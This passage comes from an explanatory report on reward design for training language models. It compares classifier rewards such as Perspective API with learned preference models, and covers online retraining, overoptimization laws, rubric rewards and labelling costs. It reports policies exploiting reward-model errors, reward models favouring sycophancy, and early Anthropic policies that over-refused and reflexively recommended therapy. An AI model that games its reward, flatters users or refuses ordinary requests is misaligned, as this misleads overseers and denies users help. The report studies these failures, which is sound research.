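With an instruction to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that instruction, the advantage disappeared. Human raters found the same pattern. With an instruction to produce offensive text, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3.

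One would expect this from the labelling instructions. During training, labellers had to put helpfulness to the user first, even if the user asked for something harmful. For the final evaluation, Ouyang and colleagues told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because that was what the researchers really cared about. The reward model therefore learned a different ranking of goals from the one used to judge the result. The comparisons mostly covered following instructions, though they could have covered toxicity.

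InstructGPT also showed no improvement on measures of social bias. In one test, a model has to choose between two versions of a sentence about a job, one with "he" and one with "she". A model with no preference would have an entropy of 1 bit. GPT-3 scored 0.735 and InstructGPT 0.737. Neither a labeller who compares individual answers nor a classifier that scores one text at a time can easily correct a bias like this, because it exists only in the pattern across many answers.

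### When helpfulness and harmlessness conflict

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, two goals that InstructGPT's labellers had to balance. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked a chatbot for assistance and chose the more helpful of two replies. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the *more harmful* reply, which the researchers then treated as the worse of the two.

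The researchers trained preference models on mixtures of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, always 42,000 in total. A model trained only on helpfulness did much worse than chance at predicting the harmlessness choices, and the reverse was also true. This shows more than a lack of coverage, because a model that had learned nothing about harm would have been right about half the time. A model that has learned to prefer detailed, cooperative answers will prefer them even when the question is about robbing a bank.

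Mixing the data mostly solved this, especially for large models. In a related test, Bai and colleagues kept all the data but raised the weight of the harmlessness comparisons tenfold. This reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% for a model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% for one with 52 billion. They suggest that large models are better at telling the two kinds of request apart, and so can apply a different standard to each.

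Even so, a reward model that predicts both kinds of choice well can produce a bad policy. At an earlier stage of the project, many policies gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive. They would recommend therapy or professional help if a user expressed any displeasure at all. Bai and colleagues think that training had gone too far on harmlessness and not far enough on helpfulness. A reply like "I can't answer that" probably earns a very good harmlessness score, and it is far easier to learn than a useful answer. (It would do equally well on a toxicity classifier.)

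The way they collected the data made this worse. Workers always picked the more harmful reply, so the conversations got worse as they went on, and the dataset contained few examples of a really good response to a harmful request. The researchers wanted the model to explain why the request was harmful and perhaps talk the user out of it, but it learned mainly what to avoid from their comparisons. Using more helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning partly fixed the problem. For future work, they recommended asking people to choose the best reply instead of the worst.

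DeepMind dealt with a similar conflict in Sparrow by adding a separate score for broken rules. Both projects suggest that, to cover a second goal, even a reward learned from comparisons needs data collected specifically for that goal.

### What labellers can judge

Human comparisons can fail to cover part of a goal even when the instructions mention it. Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful" and asked them to reward honest answers, but didn't expect them to do much fact-checking. The workers often preferred replies with broken web links. Clicking a link is about the easiest check to do, so the workers probably missed subtler falsehoods more often.

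The preference models also failed to favour honesty in one test. Researchers wrote two answers to a question about how American presidential elections work. One apologised for not knowing and suggested a web search. The other was fluent and detailed, but said that there are 270 electors and that a candidate needs at least 250 of their votes. (There are 538, and a candidate needs 270.) The models strongly favoured the second answer. They had learned only from machine-written replies, so the unfamiliar human-written text may partly explain this result. Neither answer is toxic, so a toxicity classifier's scores would give no basis for preferring the honest one either.

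Labellers can also apply an instruction too broadly. Ouyang and colleagues asked theirs to reward "epistemic humility", meaning honesty about uncertainty. A pumpkin hit by a cannonball at high speed would almost certainly explode, but when InstructGPT was asked what would happen, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed several possible outcomes. The researchers suspect that labellers had rewarded hedging in general and that the reward model learned this preference.

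Some questions are too hard to answer from the text alone. Ouyang and colleagues first asked labellers whether an output was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the output. They replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether the text contained violent content or insulted a protected group. Missing context therefore limits human judges as well as Perspective, though labellers at least see the prompt.

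A learned reward also depends on who the labellers are. InstructGPT's were about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. They agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and usually only one of them judged each comparison. Their shared taste seems to extend beyond the individuals, since reward models predicted the choices of labellers left out of the training data 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for labellers included in it. But all the labellers were hired through the same process. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that when a text mainly affects a minority, it may be better to give that group's preferences more weight than to follow the average labeller.

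### Which kind of score is easier to inspect?

Classifier rewards cover less of the intended goal, but one reason to prefer them is that a narrow score is easier to audit. Perspective has a published definition of what it scores, so anyone can write harmless sentences that name different groups and count how many score as toxic. A preference score has no definition to test against, except that people like the text. If one answer scores two points higher than another, it might be more accurate, longer, more confident or more flattering. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) attributes this ambiguity to preference labels, which record which response people chose but not why.

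This argument is good, but Perspective's history also shows its limits. Researchers could measure the bias against African-American English but couldn't explain it, because Jigsaw hadn't documented who the annotators were or exactly how they had labelled the data. Jigsaw also changed the model behind the score without notice. *Bye Bye Perspective API* acknowledges that Jigsaw still published more about its tool than its commercial rivals did about theirs. A narrow classifier borrowed from a more secretive company could still be very hard to audit.

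Preference models can also be inspected. Bai and colleagues used their preference model to score sentences about 76 occupations, changing only a gendered word. The scores varied at least as much between words for the same gender as between male and female words, so the researchers found no substantial gender bias. But an auditor has to guess which qualities to test, because there is no complete list.

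*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that preference models can score responses too highly for length, bullet points, unnecessary jargon and agreement with the user. *BiasReducer* (2026) tests for several of these biases, along with biases involving emoji, confident wording and hedging. *One Bias After Another* (2026) finds that state-of-the-art reward models still have biases toward sycophancy and overconfidence, and also favor particular models' writing styles. A policy could therefore earn a higher reward just because it was built from the same base model as its reward model.

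Length shows why these biases are hard to remove. People choose longer answers more often, and sometimes they are right to, because a longer answer can contain more of what they need. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes earlier attempts that made reward models less sensitive to length but worse at predicting human preferences overall. On prompts where people wanted the longer answer, the failure rate more than doubled. A toxicity score doesn't have this problem, but only because it doesn't measure whether an answer is complete.

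Rubrics are a compromise between the two kinds of score. Designers write separate criteria, score a response on each one and add the scores using weights that anyone can read. In *From Constitutions to Control*, the researchers had Gemma, an open model from Google, choose between responses by following the constitution that Anthropic wrote for Claude. They then fitted a rubric-based reward to those choices. The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, but the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive, so the reward increased with it. This error was visible in the sign of a single weight, whereas in an ordinary preference model it would have been hidden among millions of parameters.

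The researchers increased the penalty on sycophancy and trained three models with the new reward. The models' feedback on a piece of writing then depended much less on whether the user claimed to like it, including for kinds of writing that weren't in the training data.

A rubric still covers only the criteria somebody thought to include, and the wording of those criteria can bring back an old bias. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a study of rubric rewards in which 90.2% of the weight was on things a response should contain, rather than things it should leave out. Longer responses met more of those criteria, and the policy's answers grew longer during training.

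## What is gained by retraining the reward during optimization?

Retraining lets people correct a reward's mistakes on text that the policy has recently started to write. A fixed classifier can't be corrected this way. Retraining probably improved policies in summarization and dialogue, but it made no difference in the simple style tasks that Ziegler and colleagues tried. In simulation, most of the benefit came in the first three rounds of retraining, and some overoptimization remained afterwards.

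### Why fresh labels help

In the earlier example with three continuations, a scorer gave nonsense a reward of 12 and a cheerful sentence a reward of 2. The starting model wrote the nonsense once in 10,000 outputs, so 5,000 comparisons of four outputs each would have included it about twice. After training at β = 1, the nonsense made up 91% of the policy's output, so anyone who labels a few of the new outputs will see it.

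Suppose a labeller prefers the cheerful sentence to the nonsense. The reward model gave that choice a probability of σ(2 − 12), or about 1 in 22,000, so the Bradley–Terry loss on this comparison is about 10. The gradient on each score is close to its maximum magnitude of 1. Confident mistakes therefore get the largest corrections, and this one is easy to find because the policy keeps producing the nonsense.

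The labeller needs to see something better next to the nonsense. The loss depends only on differences between scores, so a choice between two pieces of nonsense gives no information about how nonsense compares with ordinary writing. If 91% of outputs are nonsense, about two thirds of four-way comparisons contain only nonsense. In their online runs, Ziegler and colleagues regularly showed labellers two outputs from the starting model alongside two from the current policy. They did this to track progress, but they also added the comparisons to the reward model's training data, which partly solved the problem.

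A classifier trained on web text isn't corrected this way, because the people who labelled the text never see what the policy writes. Adding more Amazon reviews wouldn't help much, since real reviewers don't write gibberish like the policy's. Jigsaw did change the model behind Perspective from time to time, but not in response to any one developer's policy. Developers could ask people to label the policy's own outputs as toxic or harmless and retrain the classifier on those labels. That should work for the same reason as fresh comparisons, but the reward would no longer be fixed.

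### Labelling while the policy trains

For their online runs, Ziegler and colleagues collected labels continuously while the policy trained on 2 million outputs. Before the policy could write its nth output, the number of labels had to reach

l(n) = N₀ + (N − N₀) · [1 − (1 − n/2,000,000)²]

where N₀ is the number of labels collected before training and N is the final total. Halfway through, the bracket equals 1 − 0.25, so three quarters of the additional labels had arrived by then. If the labellers fell behind this schedule, training paused until they caught up.

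The researchers trained the reward model once before policy training began and 19 more times during it, at equal intervals in the number of labels. Each time, they made a single pass through every label collected so far, starting again from the original language model, so the reward model did not carry over its earlier mistakes.

They compared the online policies with offline ones, whose labels all came from the starting model's outputs. The total number of labels was the same for both policies in each contest:

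| Task | Labels per policy | Online policy won | Offline policy won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment | 5,000 | 50% | 50% |
| Vivid description | 5,000 | 52% | 48% |
| Reddit summaries | 60,000 | 64% | 36% |
| News summaries | 60,000 | 65% | 35% |

(The paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit summaries, but its table of results gives 64%.)

On the style tasks, policies trained on 5,000 and 20,000 comparisons did about equally well, so the reward model had little left to learn from extra labels of any kind. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that style needs few labels because language models already represent things like sentiment. The KL target also kept the style policies close to the text people had labelled. The summarizers wrote up to 75 tokens and had only a constant β instead of a KL target, so they probably moved further from their labelled text.

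The summarization results favour online labelling, but differences between training runs make them noisy, as in the sentiment experiment. On Reddit posts, the summarizer trained on 60,000 labels won only 40% of the time against one trained on 30,000. Extra labels are unlikely to have made it worse, so this result probably reflects noise. It is 10 points from an even split, and the 64% result is only slightly further, at 14 points.

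The online summarizer also scored about 3 ROUGE points higher on news articles, but Ziegler and colleagues warn that this gap could be largely noise. They still concluded that online collection was necessary for the best summaries, and noticed that the offline Reddit model's summaries were often inaccurate. Similar win rates on two datasets make luck a less likely explanation. An advantage for online labelling seems more likely than not, though its size is uncertain.

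Online labelling didn't stop the summarizers from copying. The labellers liked copied sentences, so fresh labels from them could only confirm that preference.

### From continuous labelling to batches

Continuous labelling was hard to run because the software had to collect labels, train the reward model and train the policy at once. A bug in any part could break the whole run. To debug one part, the researchers often had to switch back to offline training for a while.

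Quality control suffered most from retraining the reward during optimization. Scale AI had to return answers quickly, so by the time it identified a careless worker, the reward model might already have learned from that person's choices. Scale also tested workers with hidden questions whose answers it knew. Those questions used text from the starting model, so they became easier to tell apart from the real ones as the policy's writing changed. The researchers often discovered a drop in quality only after a run had finished.

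Ziegler and colleagues therefore planned to collect labels in batches. They would label outputs from the starting model, train a reward model, freeze it, and train the policy. Then they would label a batch of the new policy's outputs and repeat. This still corrects the reward model on recent text, but leaves time to check the labels before any model trains on them. They cite an earlier dialogue study in which online and batched training performed about equally well in simulation. Stiennon and colleagues adopted batches for the next summarization project.

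### Weekly updates at Anthropic

Bai and colleagues call their version "iterated online" training, although it proceeded in rounds. For about five weeks, they updated their preference models and policies roughly once a week and had crowdworkers talk to the new policies. They then trained the next preference model on the workers' choices and all the earlier data.

Bai and colleagues retrained their preference models during optimization because the models became less reliable at high scores. In one test, they trained a separate preference model on each half of their comparisons, then trained a policy against the first model and used the second to check its progress. The two models' scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the first model scored the policy higher than the second did, which suggests that the policy had begun to exploit the first model's errors. They blamed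 a shortage of very good responses in the training data. A policy trained to score well can help supply such responses.

Reinforcement learning also makes a policy's outputs less varied, so workers could end up comparing near-copies of the same answer. To counter this, the researchers deployed several versions of the policy at once, from different stages of training and different weeks.

Crowdworkers clearly preferred the final models to ones trained without the weekly data. But the final models also had about 20% more comparisons and better training settings, so Bai and colleagues ran a controlled test. They trained two policies, each with a preference model that had learned from 44,000 comparisons. For the first policy, all the comparisons were between responses from the initial model. For the second, a third were between responses from the initial model, a third between responses from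 the weekly policies, and a third between responses that an earlier preference model had picked as the best of several (usually 16). Everything else was the same, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixture.

This is better evidence than the 2019 summaries, because neither the amount of data nor the settings can explain the result. It doesn't isolate the effect of the weekly updates, though. A third of the winning mixture came from best-of-16 selection, which also supplies better responses and requires no reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers probably became more skilled as the project went on, so the later labels may have been better for that reason too.

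The weekly data had other limits. All 22,000 new comparisons were about helpfulness, so they did little to correct mistakes about harmful requests. Even for helpfulness, crowdworkers' preferences during training did not match the preference model's predictions, and their choices became harder to predict as the responses improved. The final preference model correctly predicted 74% of comparisons between the initial model's responses, 70% of those involving preselected responses, and 67% of those involving the weekly policies.

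### The overoptimization law over several rounds

Gao and colleagues extended their single-round law to this kind of training. Suppose the policy trains for k rounds, with new labels and a new reward model before each one. Each round covers an equal share of the total distance d, where distance is again the square root of the KL divergence. By the single-round law, a round of length d/k adds (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)) to the gold reward. The sum over k rounds is

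R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

which is the single-round result plus βd log k.

With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gold reward in a single round peaks at 1.36, when d = 2.72. Covering the same distance in four rounds adds 0.5 × 2.72 × log 4, or 1.88, for a total of 3.24. Each round is only 0.68 long and adds 0.81, so the policy gets a new reward model long before the old one stops being useful.

| Rounds | Distance per round | Gold reward at d = 2.72 |
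|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.72 | 1.36 |
| 2 | 1.36 | 2.30 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 3.24 |
| 8 | 0.34 | 4.19 |

Retraining also moves the peak. If each of the four rounds continues to its own peak, the total distance is 10.9, or about 118 nats, and the gold reward is 5.44. A single round over the same distance would end with a gold reward of −2.10.

In the table, each doubling of the number of rounds adds 0.94, which can't continue forever. The single-round formula has an infinite slope at zero distance, so it greatly overestimates the value of very short rounds. Gao and colleagues expect the extended law to fail beyond some number of rounds, but they don't know how many.

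Gao and colleagues assume that α and β stay the same from round to round, so each new reward model is as good for the current policy as the first was for the starting model. The falling accuracy in the Anthropic project is a reason to doubt this, although a growing dataset could improve later reward models. They also assume that distances add up across rounds, based on how the KL divergence grew within single runs. But if a later round reversed some of the earlier changes, the total distance would be smaller than the sum of the distances from each round.

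The added term contains β but not α. Under this law, retraining therefore reduces the damage from failures on unfamiliar text, but not the effect of ordinary noise in the reward model, which is reflected in α.

### Four rounds with a simulated labeller

Gao and colleagues left their extended law for others to test. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) came closest to testing it in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. A 7-billion-parameter reward model stood in for the human labeller. In each of four rounds, it compared responses that the current policy gave to 1,000 instructions. The researchers then trained a 70-million-parameter reward model and used it to train a 410-million-parameter policy. They repeated most set-ups with eight random seeds, so run-to-run variation is less of a worry here than in the human experiments.

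The gold reward rose over the rounds, and the gap between it and the small reward model's score narrowed. The law predicts shrinking gains. In the example above, the second round adds 0.94, the third 0.55, and the fourth 0.39. The simulated gains also shrank, and most methods improved little after the third round. A small amount of overoptimization remained after the fourth round in every version tested.

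Training each reward model on all comparisons collected so far worked best. Training on only the newest 1,000, or on a sample of 1,000 from all rounds, worked less well but still clearly beat a single round. Beyond about 200 nats, the gold reward fell below zero in the first round but stayed above zero in the fourth round for all three versions. The version trained on only the newest data used no more comparisons than the first round did, so its advantage must have come from the text being compared.

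Pooling also gives the reward model more data, an advantage that has little to do with freshness. By the fourth round, the pooled reward model had 4,000 comparisons instead of 1,000. Gao and colleagues had found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance, so quadrupling such a small dataset could help a lot wherever the extra text came from. The main experiments don't include a reward model trained on 4,000 comparisons of the starting model's responses, which would show how much the larger dataset helps by itself.

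Wolf and colleagues also tested where the policy should begin each round. Returning to the starting model each time, as Bai and colleagues had done, worked best. Continuing from the previous round's policy worked worst. Once that policy had learned to exploit one reward model, its output was less varied and it had trouble recovering, even with a better reward model. In the third and fourth rounds, its average gold reward never rose above zero.

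This makes the comparison with the law rather loose. Gao and colleagues assume that each round continues from where the last one stopped, but the most successful policies started over each round. The gain predicted by the law also comes from stopping each round early, but Wolf and colleagues trained for 6,000 steps per round, often well past the peak. The failures they saw when continuing therefore don't show that a series of short rounds would fail. The simulation supports the prediction that each retraining helps less than the last, but it can't confirm the βd log k formula.

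Retraining may also provide some of the benefit without new labels. Krishna and Sahoo (2024), in *Solving the Inverse Alignment Problem for Efficient RLHF*, periodically paused training and refitted the reward model on the existing comparisons that best matched the current policy. They report better alignment and faster training than with an ordinary frozen reward model. This should help when a large collection of comparisons contains relevant examples that are outweighed by the rest of the data, but it can't correct an exploit that appears nowhere in the collection.

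### Scoring criteria that change with the policy

Several projects in 2026 updated written criteria instead of a reward model's scores. In *EVOLM*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2026) trained a single 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B, both to answer prompts and to write a rubric for judging the answers to each prompt. A smaller frozen model scored the answers using the rubric. Training alternated between the two tasks every 50 steps.

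The researchers trained the rubric writer without human labels. They paired a current answer from the policy with one it had written 20 to 100 steps earlier, and treated the current one as better. Rubrics were rewarded for widening the gap between the two answers' scores. The method depends on the policy improving. If the policy had started to exploit its rubrics, its newer answers might be worse, and the pairs would teach the rubric writer to favour the exploit.

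The comparison included Skywork-RM-V2, a downloadable reward model trained on preference comparisons, which the researchers kept frozen. It was by far the most accurate at picking the better response on RewardBench 2, but it produced the weakest policy:

| Reward | Accuracy on RewardBench 2 | Policy's average on 12 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork reward model, frozen | 86.4% | 59.7% |
| Rubrics from GPT-4.1, no training | 36.6% | 66.7% |
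| Rubrics from Qwen3-8B, no training | 26.2% | 67.5% |
| Rubric writer trained first, then frozen | 46.0% | 68.3% |
| Rubric writer updated with the policy | 46.0% | 69.3% |

Updating the rubric writer during the policy's training added 1.0 of the 9.6 points between the first and last rows. Rubrics from an untrained Qwen3-8B, which couldn't adapt to the policy, account for 7.8 points, and training the rubric writer in advance added 0.8. These results give only weak support to Li and colleagues' explanation, which attributes the gap to fixed criteria that can't adapt as the policy changes.

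Even that last point may overstate the effect of updating. The policy wasn't changing while the frozen rubric writer trained, so the rubric writer couldn't learn from pairs of older and newer answers and had to use pairs made by other methods. When Li and colleagues trained the updated version on pairs made by those methods too, it scored 68.6%, only 0.3 to 0.6 points above the frozen versions. Other changes to the set-up, such as the size of the judge or the wording of the prompt, gave averages from 66.5% to 69.5%.

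The Skywork result is still a useful warning about reusing existing reward models. The policy trained with the Skywork reward matched the others on school mathematics but did much worse on code and logic puzzles, scoring 47.9% on one coding benchmark, compared with 86.2% for the policy trained with updated rubrics. Overoptimization is a plausible cause, though the researchers didn't compare answer quality with the reward during training. Learning from human comparisons evidently didn't make this reward safe to optimize for a new policy on new tasks.

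More updating doesn't guarantee more improvement. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, ran EvoLM's alternating schedule for 1,000 steps. Between steps 500 and 1,000, the average over five benchmarks rose only from 60.8 to 61.0. The policy learns from differences among eight answers to the same prompt, and by the end all eight received the same reward on 44% of prompts, up from 27% in the middle of training. The researchers then switched to updating the rubrics only when rewards stopped separating the answers. This raised the average on eight benchmarks to 73.0, compared with 71.3 for EvoLM. (The EvoLM scores are identical to those in the original paper, so this isn't an independent replication of it.)

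In *EvoRubrics*, Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a larger benefit from updating. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical questions and updated its rubric writer at every step. On difficult questions, the policy earned 36.6% of the available points, compared with 27.8% for a policy trained on fixed criteria written in advance. A policy trained with a frozen rubric writer scored between the two, at no more than 34.5%, so updating added at least 2 points. However, each experiment ran only once, and the same model judged the answers in training and in the final test.

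Unlike EvoLM, the main version used an outside reference, a set of criteria written in advance. The rubric writer was rewarded partly for staying close to those criteria and partly for rubrics that helped the policy improve its answers by them. Ding and colleagues also tried a version without the reference. It still reached 34.0% on the difficult questions, but on a second medical benchmark it scored 41.7%, well below the model's 56.0% before any training. The version with the reference scored 60.5%. Without the reference, rubrics that changed with the policy transferred about as badly as fixed ones, which scored 42.2%.

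## What does each reward cost?

An existing classifier costs almost nothing at first because someone else has already paid for the labels. By a 2026 estimate, buying the human comparisons behind OpenAI's 2020 summarization reward would cost about $84,000, not including the researchers' time. The gap has narrowed, partly because a language model can now label a comparison for one or two cents. Developers who relied on Perspective API also faced costs later, when Google Jigsaw changed the scores without notice and then decided to close the service.

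### The price of human comparisons

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues got good results from 5,000 comparisons on each style task and used up to 60,000 on each summarization task. A year later, Stiennon and colleagues collected 64,832 comparisons of Reddit summaries. This took thousands of hours of labelling, paid by the hour, so each comparison probably took about two minutes or more on average. Labellers wrote down what each summary seemed to mean before they saw the post. They then marked on a nine-point scale which summary was better and how sure they were.

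The researchers also couldn't afford an equally large set of carefully written human summaries, so we don't know whether spending the same money on examples to imitate would have helped as much.

Neither paper gives a price per label. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a human preference label costs $1.30, based on a 2022 project in which crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful replies from a chatbot. That project spent at least $60,000 on roughly 39,000 to 45,000 samples. At $1.30 each, 5,000 comparisons would cost $6,500, 60,000 would cost $78,000, and 64,832 would cost about $84,000. At $15 an hour, $84,000 would pay for 5,600 hours, which is roughly consistent with "thousands of labeler hours". But the estimate is for a different task and covers only the annotators' pay.

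Label counts can also be misleading. Ziegler and colleagues sent 5% of their questions to five people to measure agreement, so a hundred questions needed 120 answers, and 60,000 labels covered only about 50,000 distinct questions. But their counts leave out quality-control questions and all the answers from workers whom the labelling company, Scale AI, later rejected. This unused work could easily outweigh the labels used for training in a short project, although it was modest for the longer runs.

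### Paying for agreement

The 2020 project put much more effort into supervision. The table shows how often two people chose the same output. The 2019 labellers chose among four outputs and the 2020 labellers between two, so random guessing would produce different agreement rates.

| Who made the two choices | Sentiment, 2019 | Reddit summaries, 2019 | Reddit summaries, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labellers | 38% | 46% | 72% |
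| A labeller and a researcher | 44% | 38% | 77% (73% over all training data) |
| Two researchers | 62% | 61% | 73% |
| Random guessing | 25% | 25% | 50% |

Rescaling each rate so that guessing scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1 allows a rough comparison between the years. Agreement between labellers and researchers on Reddit summaries then rises from 0.17 to 0.54, or to 0.46 over all the training data. Agreement between researchers hardly changes, at 0.48 in 2019 and 0.46 in 2020. The task apparently hadn't become much easier for careful judges, so the improvement probably came from choosing and training the labellers better.

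In the 2019 summarization task, labellers agreed with each other more often than with the researchers, as one would expect if many labellers were mainly looking for copied sentences.

Stiennon and colleagues' count of 64,832 comparisons does not include the work of preparing and supporting the labellers. The researchers first did many comparisons themselves and discussed their disagreements. New labellers then went through paid training, where they were sometimes shown which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept labellers who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. They also built a labelling website, answered questions in a shared chat room, held office hours and sometimes discussed disagreements on video calls.

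Asking several people to label the same comparison can also improve the labels. Taking the majority choice of three labellers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, but it triples the price of each comparison. The researchers usually bought one label per comparison and spent the money on more comparisons. By the end, these extra comparisons added little accuracy. Doubling their number raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1%, while doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8%. At $1.30 per label, the last doubling, from about 32,000 comparisons to 64,000, would cost roughly $42,000.

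### How a reward model spreads the expense

Ziegler and colleagues trained each policy on two million outputs, too many for people to score. They had one label for about every 33 outputs in the 60,000-label summarization runs and one for every 400 in the 5,000-label style runs. Comparing all two million in groups of four would have taken 500,000 human choices, or $650,000 at $1.30 each. Once the reward model is trained, scoring another output takes only computing time.

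Stiennon and colleagues needed about 320 GPU-days (one GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day) to train their 6.7-billion-parameter policy with reinforcement learning. If a processor rents for $2 an hour, the training would cost about $15,000, well below the estimate for the labels.

Using a classifier as the reward would probably save only a small part of this computing cost. The policy would still have to generate about a million summaries, token by token, and then be trained on them. A small classifier is cheaper to run than the reward model Stiennon and colleagues used, which was as large as the policy, but even that model processes each finished summary only once.

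Ziegler and colleagues tried to save computation by using one network as both policy and reward model. They couldn't make it work because the reward model had at most 60,000 labels to train on, while the policy had two million outputs. Keeping the shared network good at both tasks would have required many passes over the labels, which would have caused overfitting.

### Who paid for the classifier's labels?

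Perspective was free throughout its decade of operation and returned a score in about 100 milliseconds, according to *Bye Bye Perspective API*. At that speed, scoring two million outputs would take about 56 hours one at a time, or less with parallel requests. Jigsaw's *A Guide to Help You Get Started with Perspective API* says the company made the service free so that anyone could use it. Jigsaw limited how much text each user could send but would raise the limit on request.

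Jigsaw built Perspective using hundreds of thousands of comments tagged by thousands of human moderators, according to the documentation for the *perspective package*, a tool for using the service from R. A later version was trained on 38 million records.

A single class label is cheap. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, paid $416 for human labels on 5,000 comments, or 8.3 cents each. Faal and colleagues' toxicity classifier learned from about 1.8 million comments. At that rate, one label for each would cost about $150,000, more than the estimate for all the comparisons in the 2020 summarization project. Classifiers look cheap because many users share the cost of the labels and none of them sees it.

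Labelling abuse also requires people to read it. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) warn in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* that reading highly toxic text can do lasting psychological harm. Using an existing classifier spares a new group of people from this work.

Developers can reuse comparisons too. Stiennon and colleagues published their comparisons, and Banerjee and colleagues used them six years later without paying anyone to label them again. The low price therefore comes from reusing labels and has little to do with whether those labels are classes or comparisons.

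Training on borrowed comparisons can also make a model worse. Banerjee and colleagues trained models on a public collection of preferences inferred from Reddit votes. All three model families they tried performed worse after this training than before it. They suggest that votes reflect humour and visibility as well as helpfulness, and that forum comments are poor examples of how an assistant should reply. Models improved steadily when trained on increasing amounts of another public collection, whose annotators had compared assistants' replies under explicit guidelines.

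### When a "fixed" reward changes

When Jigsaw retrained Perspective, users couldn't stay on an older version. The company announced some changes but warned that it couldn't announce them all.

Pozzobon and colleagues measured the effect using RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that OpenAI also used to test InstructGPT. The collection's published Perspective scores dated from 2020 or earlier. In February 2023, they rescored the same text with Perspective. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 changed the other way. The paper reports a 49% net fall in toxic prompts, but the fall in its own counts, from 21,744 to 11,676, is 46%.

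Many of the new scores were better. "Arthropods are invertebrate animals that" fell from 0.84 to 0.11, and an opening about an Indonesian football club whose name includes "Semen" fell from 0.87 to 0.01. Some openings with obvious obscenities rose from below 0.25 to above 0.75. Jigsaw had good reasons to retrain the classifier, but researchers could no longer compare old scores with new ones.

This affected HELM, a public benchmark then only about six months old. Its maintainers scored each language model's outputs once, when they added the model. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same saved outputs for all 37 models, the share of outputs rated toxic changed for 13 models, and 24 moved in the ranking. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th place to 23rd, where 1st is the least toxic.

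Changes to Perspective can also make a new detoxification method look better than it is. Papers often copied older methods' scores from earlier publications, so a new method could appear to win partly because Perspective now gave lower scores. For example, UDDIA had a worst-case toxicity score of 33.2% when it was published, but rescoring the same text a few months later gave 23.6%.

Pozzobon and colleagues studied evaluation rather than training, but a reward based on Perspective scores would change in the same way. If the reward were 1 minus the score, the sentence opening about arthropods would have received a reward of 0.16 under the old version and 0.89 under the new one. With β at 0.1, the ideal policy's probability of writing it, relative to a sentence whose score had stayed the same, would rise about 1,500-fold. If Jigsaw had updated the service halfway through a training run, the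 policy would have started learning a different goal, and the experimenter might never have known. A frozen reward model on the developer's own computer would not change this way.

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that the Perspective API will close after December 31, 2026. Jigsaw gives lower demand for a standalone tool as one reason, and offers no direct help with moving to another. After the closure, nobody will be able to repeat Wu and colleagues' toxicity training with its original reward.

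*Bye Bye Perspective API* comes with an archive of Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. This will help people check old evaluations, but reinforcement learning needs scores for sentences the policy has just written. Somebody could train a substitute on the archived scores, though it would presumably learn Perspective's mistakes too.

Like Perspective, OpenAI's moderation service is free, but users reach it through a name that always points to the latest version, so its scores may change as Perspective's did. Anyone can download the Detoxify classifier and keep a copy that stays the same. However, it covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's 18, and according to its documentation, it scores profanity as toxic regardless of tone or intent. Developers can also train and keep their own classifier, for example with the large collection of comments with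 toxicity and identity labels that Jigsaw released in 2019, as VentureBeat's *Jigsaw's AI-powered toxic language detector is now processing 500 million requests daily* reports.

### Labels from a language model

Language models can now do much of the labelling. Banerjee and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter model write conversations that each ended with two possible replies, and a 32-billion-parameter model choose the better reply. They did the same for summaries. Their bill, at commercial prices from July 2026, was:

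| | Helpfulness | Summarization |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the text | $16 | $13 |
| Judging it | $1,053 | $2,112 |
| Labelled pairs | 105,128 | 109,639 |
| Cost per pair | $0.0102 | $0.0194 |

A human label costs an estimated 127 times as much as an AI label for helpfulness and 67 times as much for summarization. At the AI price, 64,832 summary comparisons would cost about $1,260. Nearly all of that is for judging, because the judge voted 32 times on each pair, with the two candidates in random order. A single vote on a helpfulness pair cost about 0.03 cents.

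The researchers then spent equal amounts on human and AI labels and used each kind to train three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using Direct Preference Optimization rather than a separate reward model. A thousand dollars buys about 98,000 AI-labelled helpfulness pairs or 769 human-labelled ones. At equal cost, models trained on human data never did better than those trained on AI data. Most of the improvement from AI data came within the first few hundred dollars, and then more data stopped helping. With $13,000 of human data, or 10,000 comparisons, two of the three models did better on helpfulness than they had with any amount of AI data, but none did on summarization. The Llama model's summaries beat the reference 59% of the time with that much human data, and 72% at best with AI data.

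The human and AI labels were applied to different texts, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. The human comparisons for summarization dated from 2020 and covered summaries by Reddit users and much older models. The AI-labelled pairs came from a newer model, and training began by imitating the preferred texts, so some of the advantage may have come from better writing. Another language model also judged the results, though it agreed with two of the researchers about as often as they agreed with each other.

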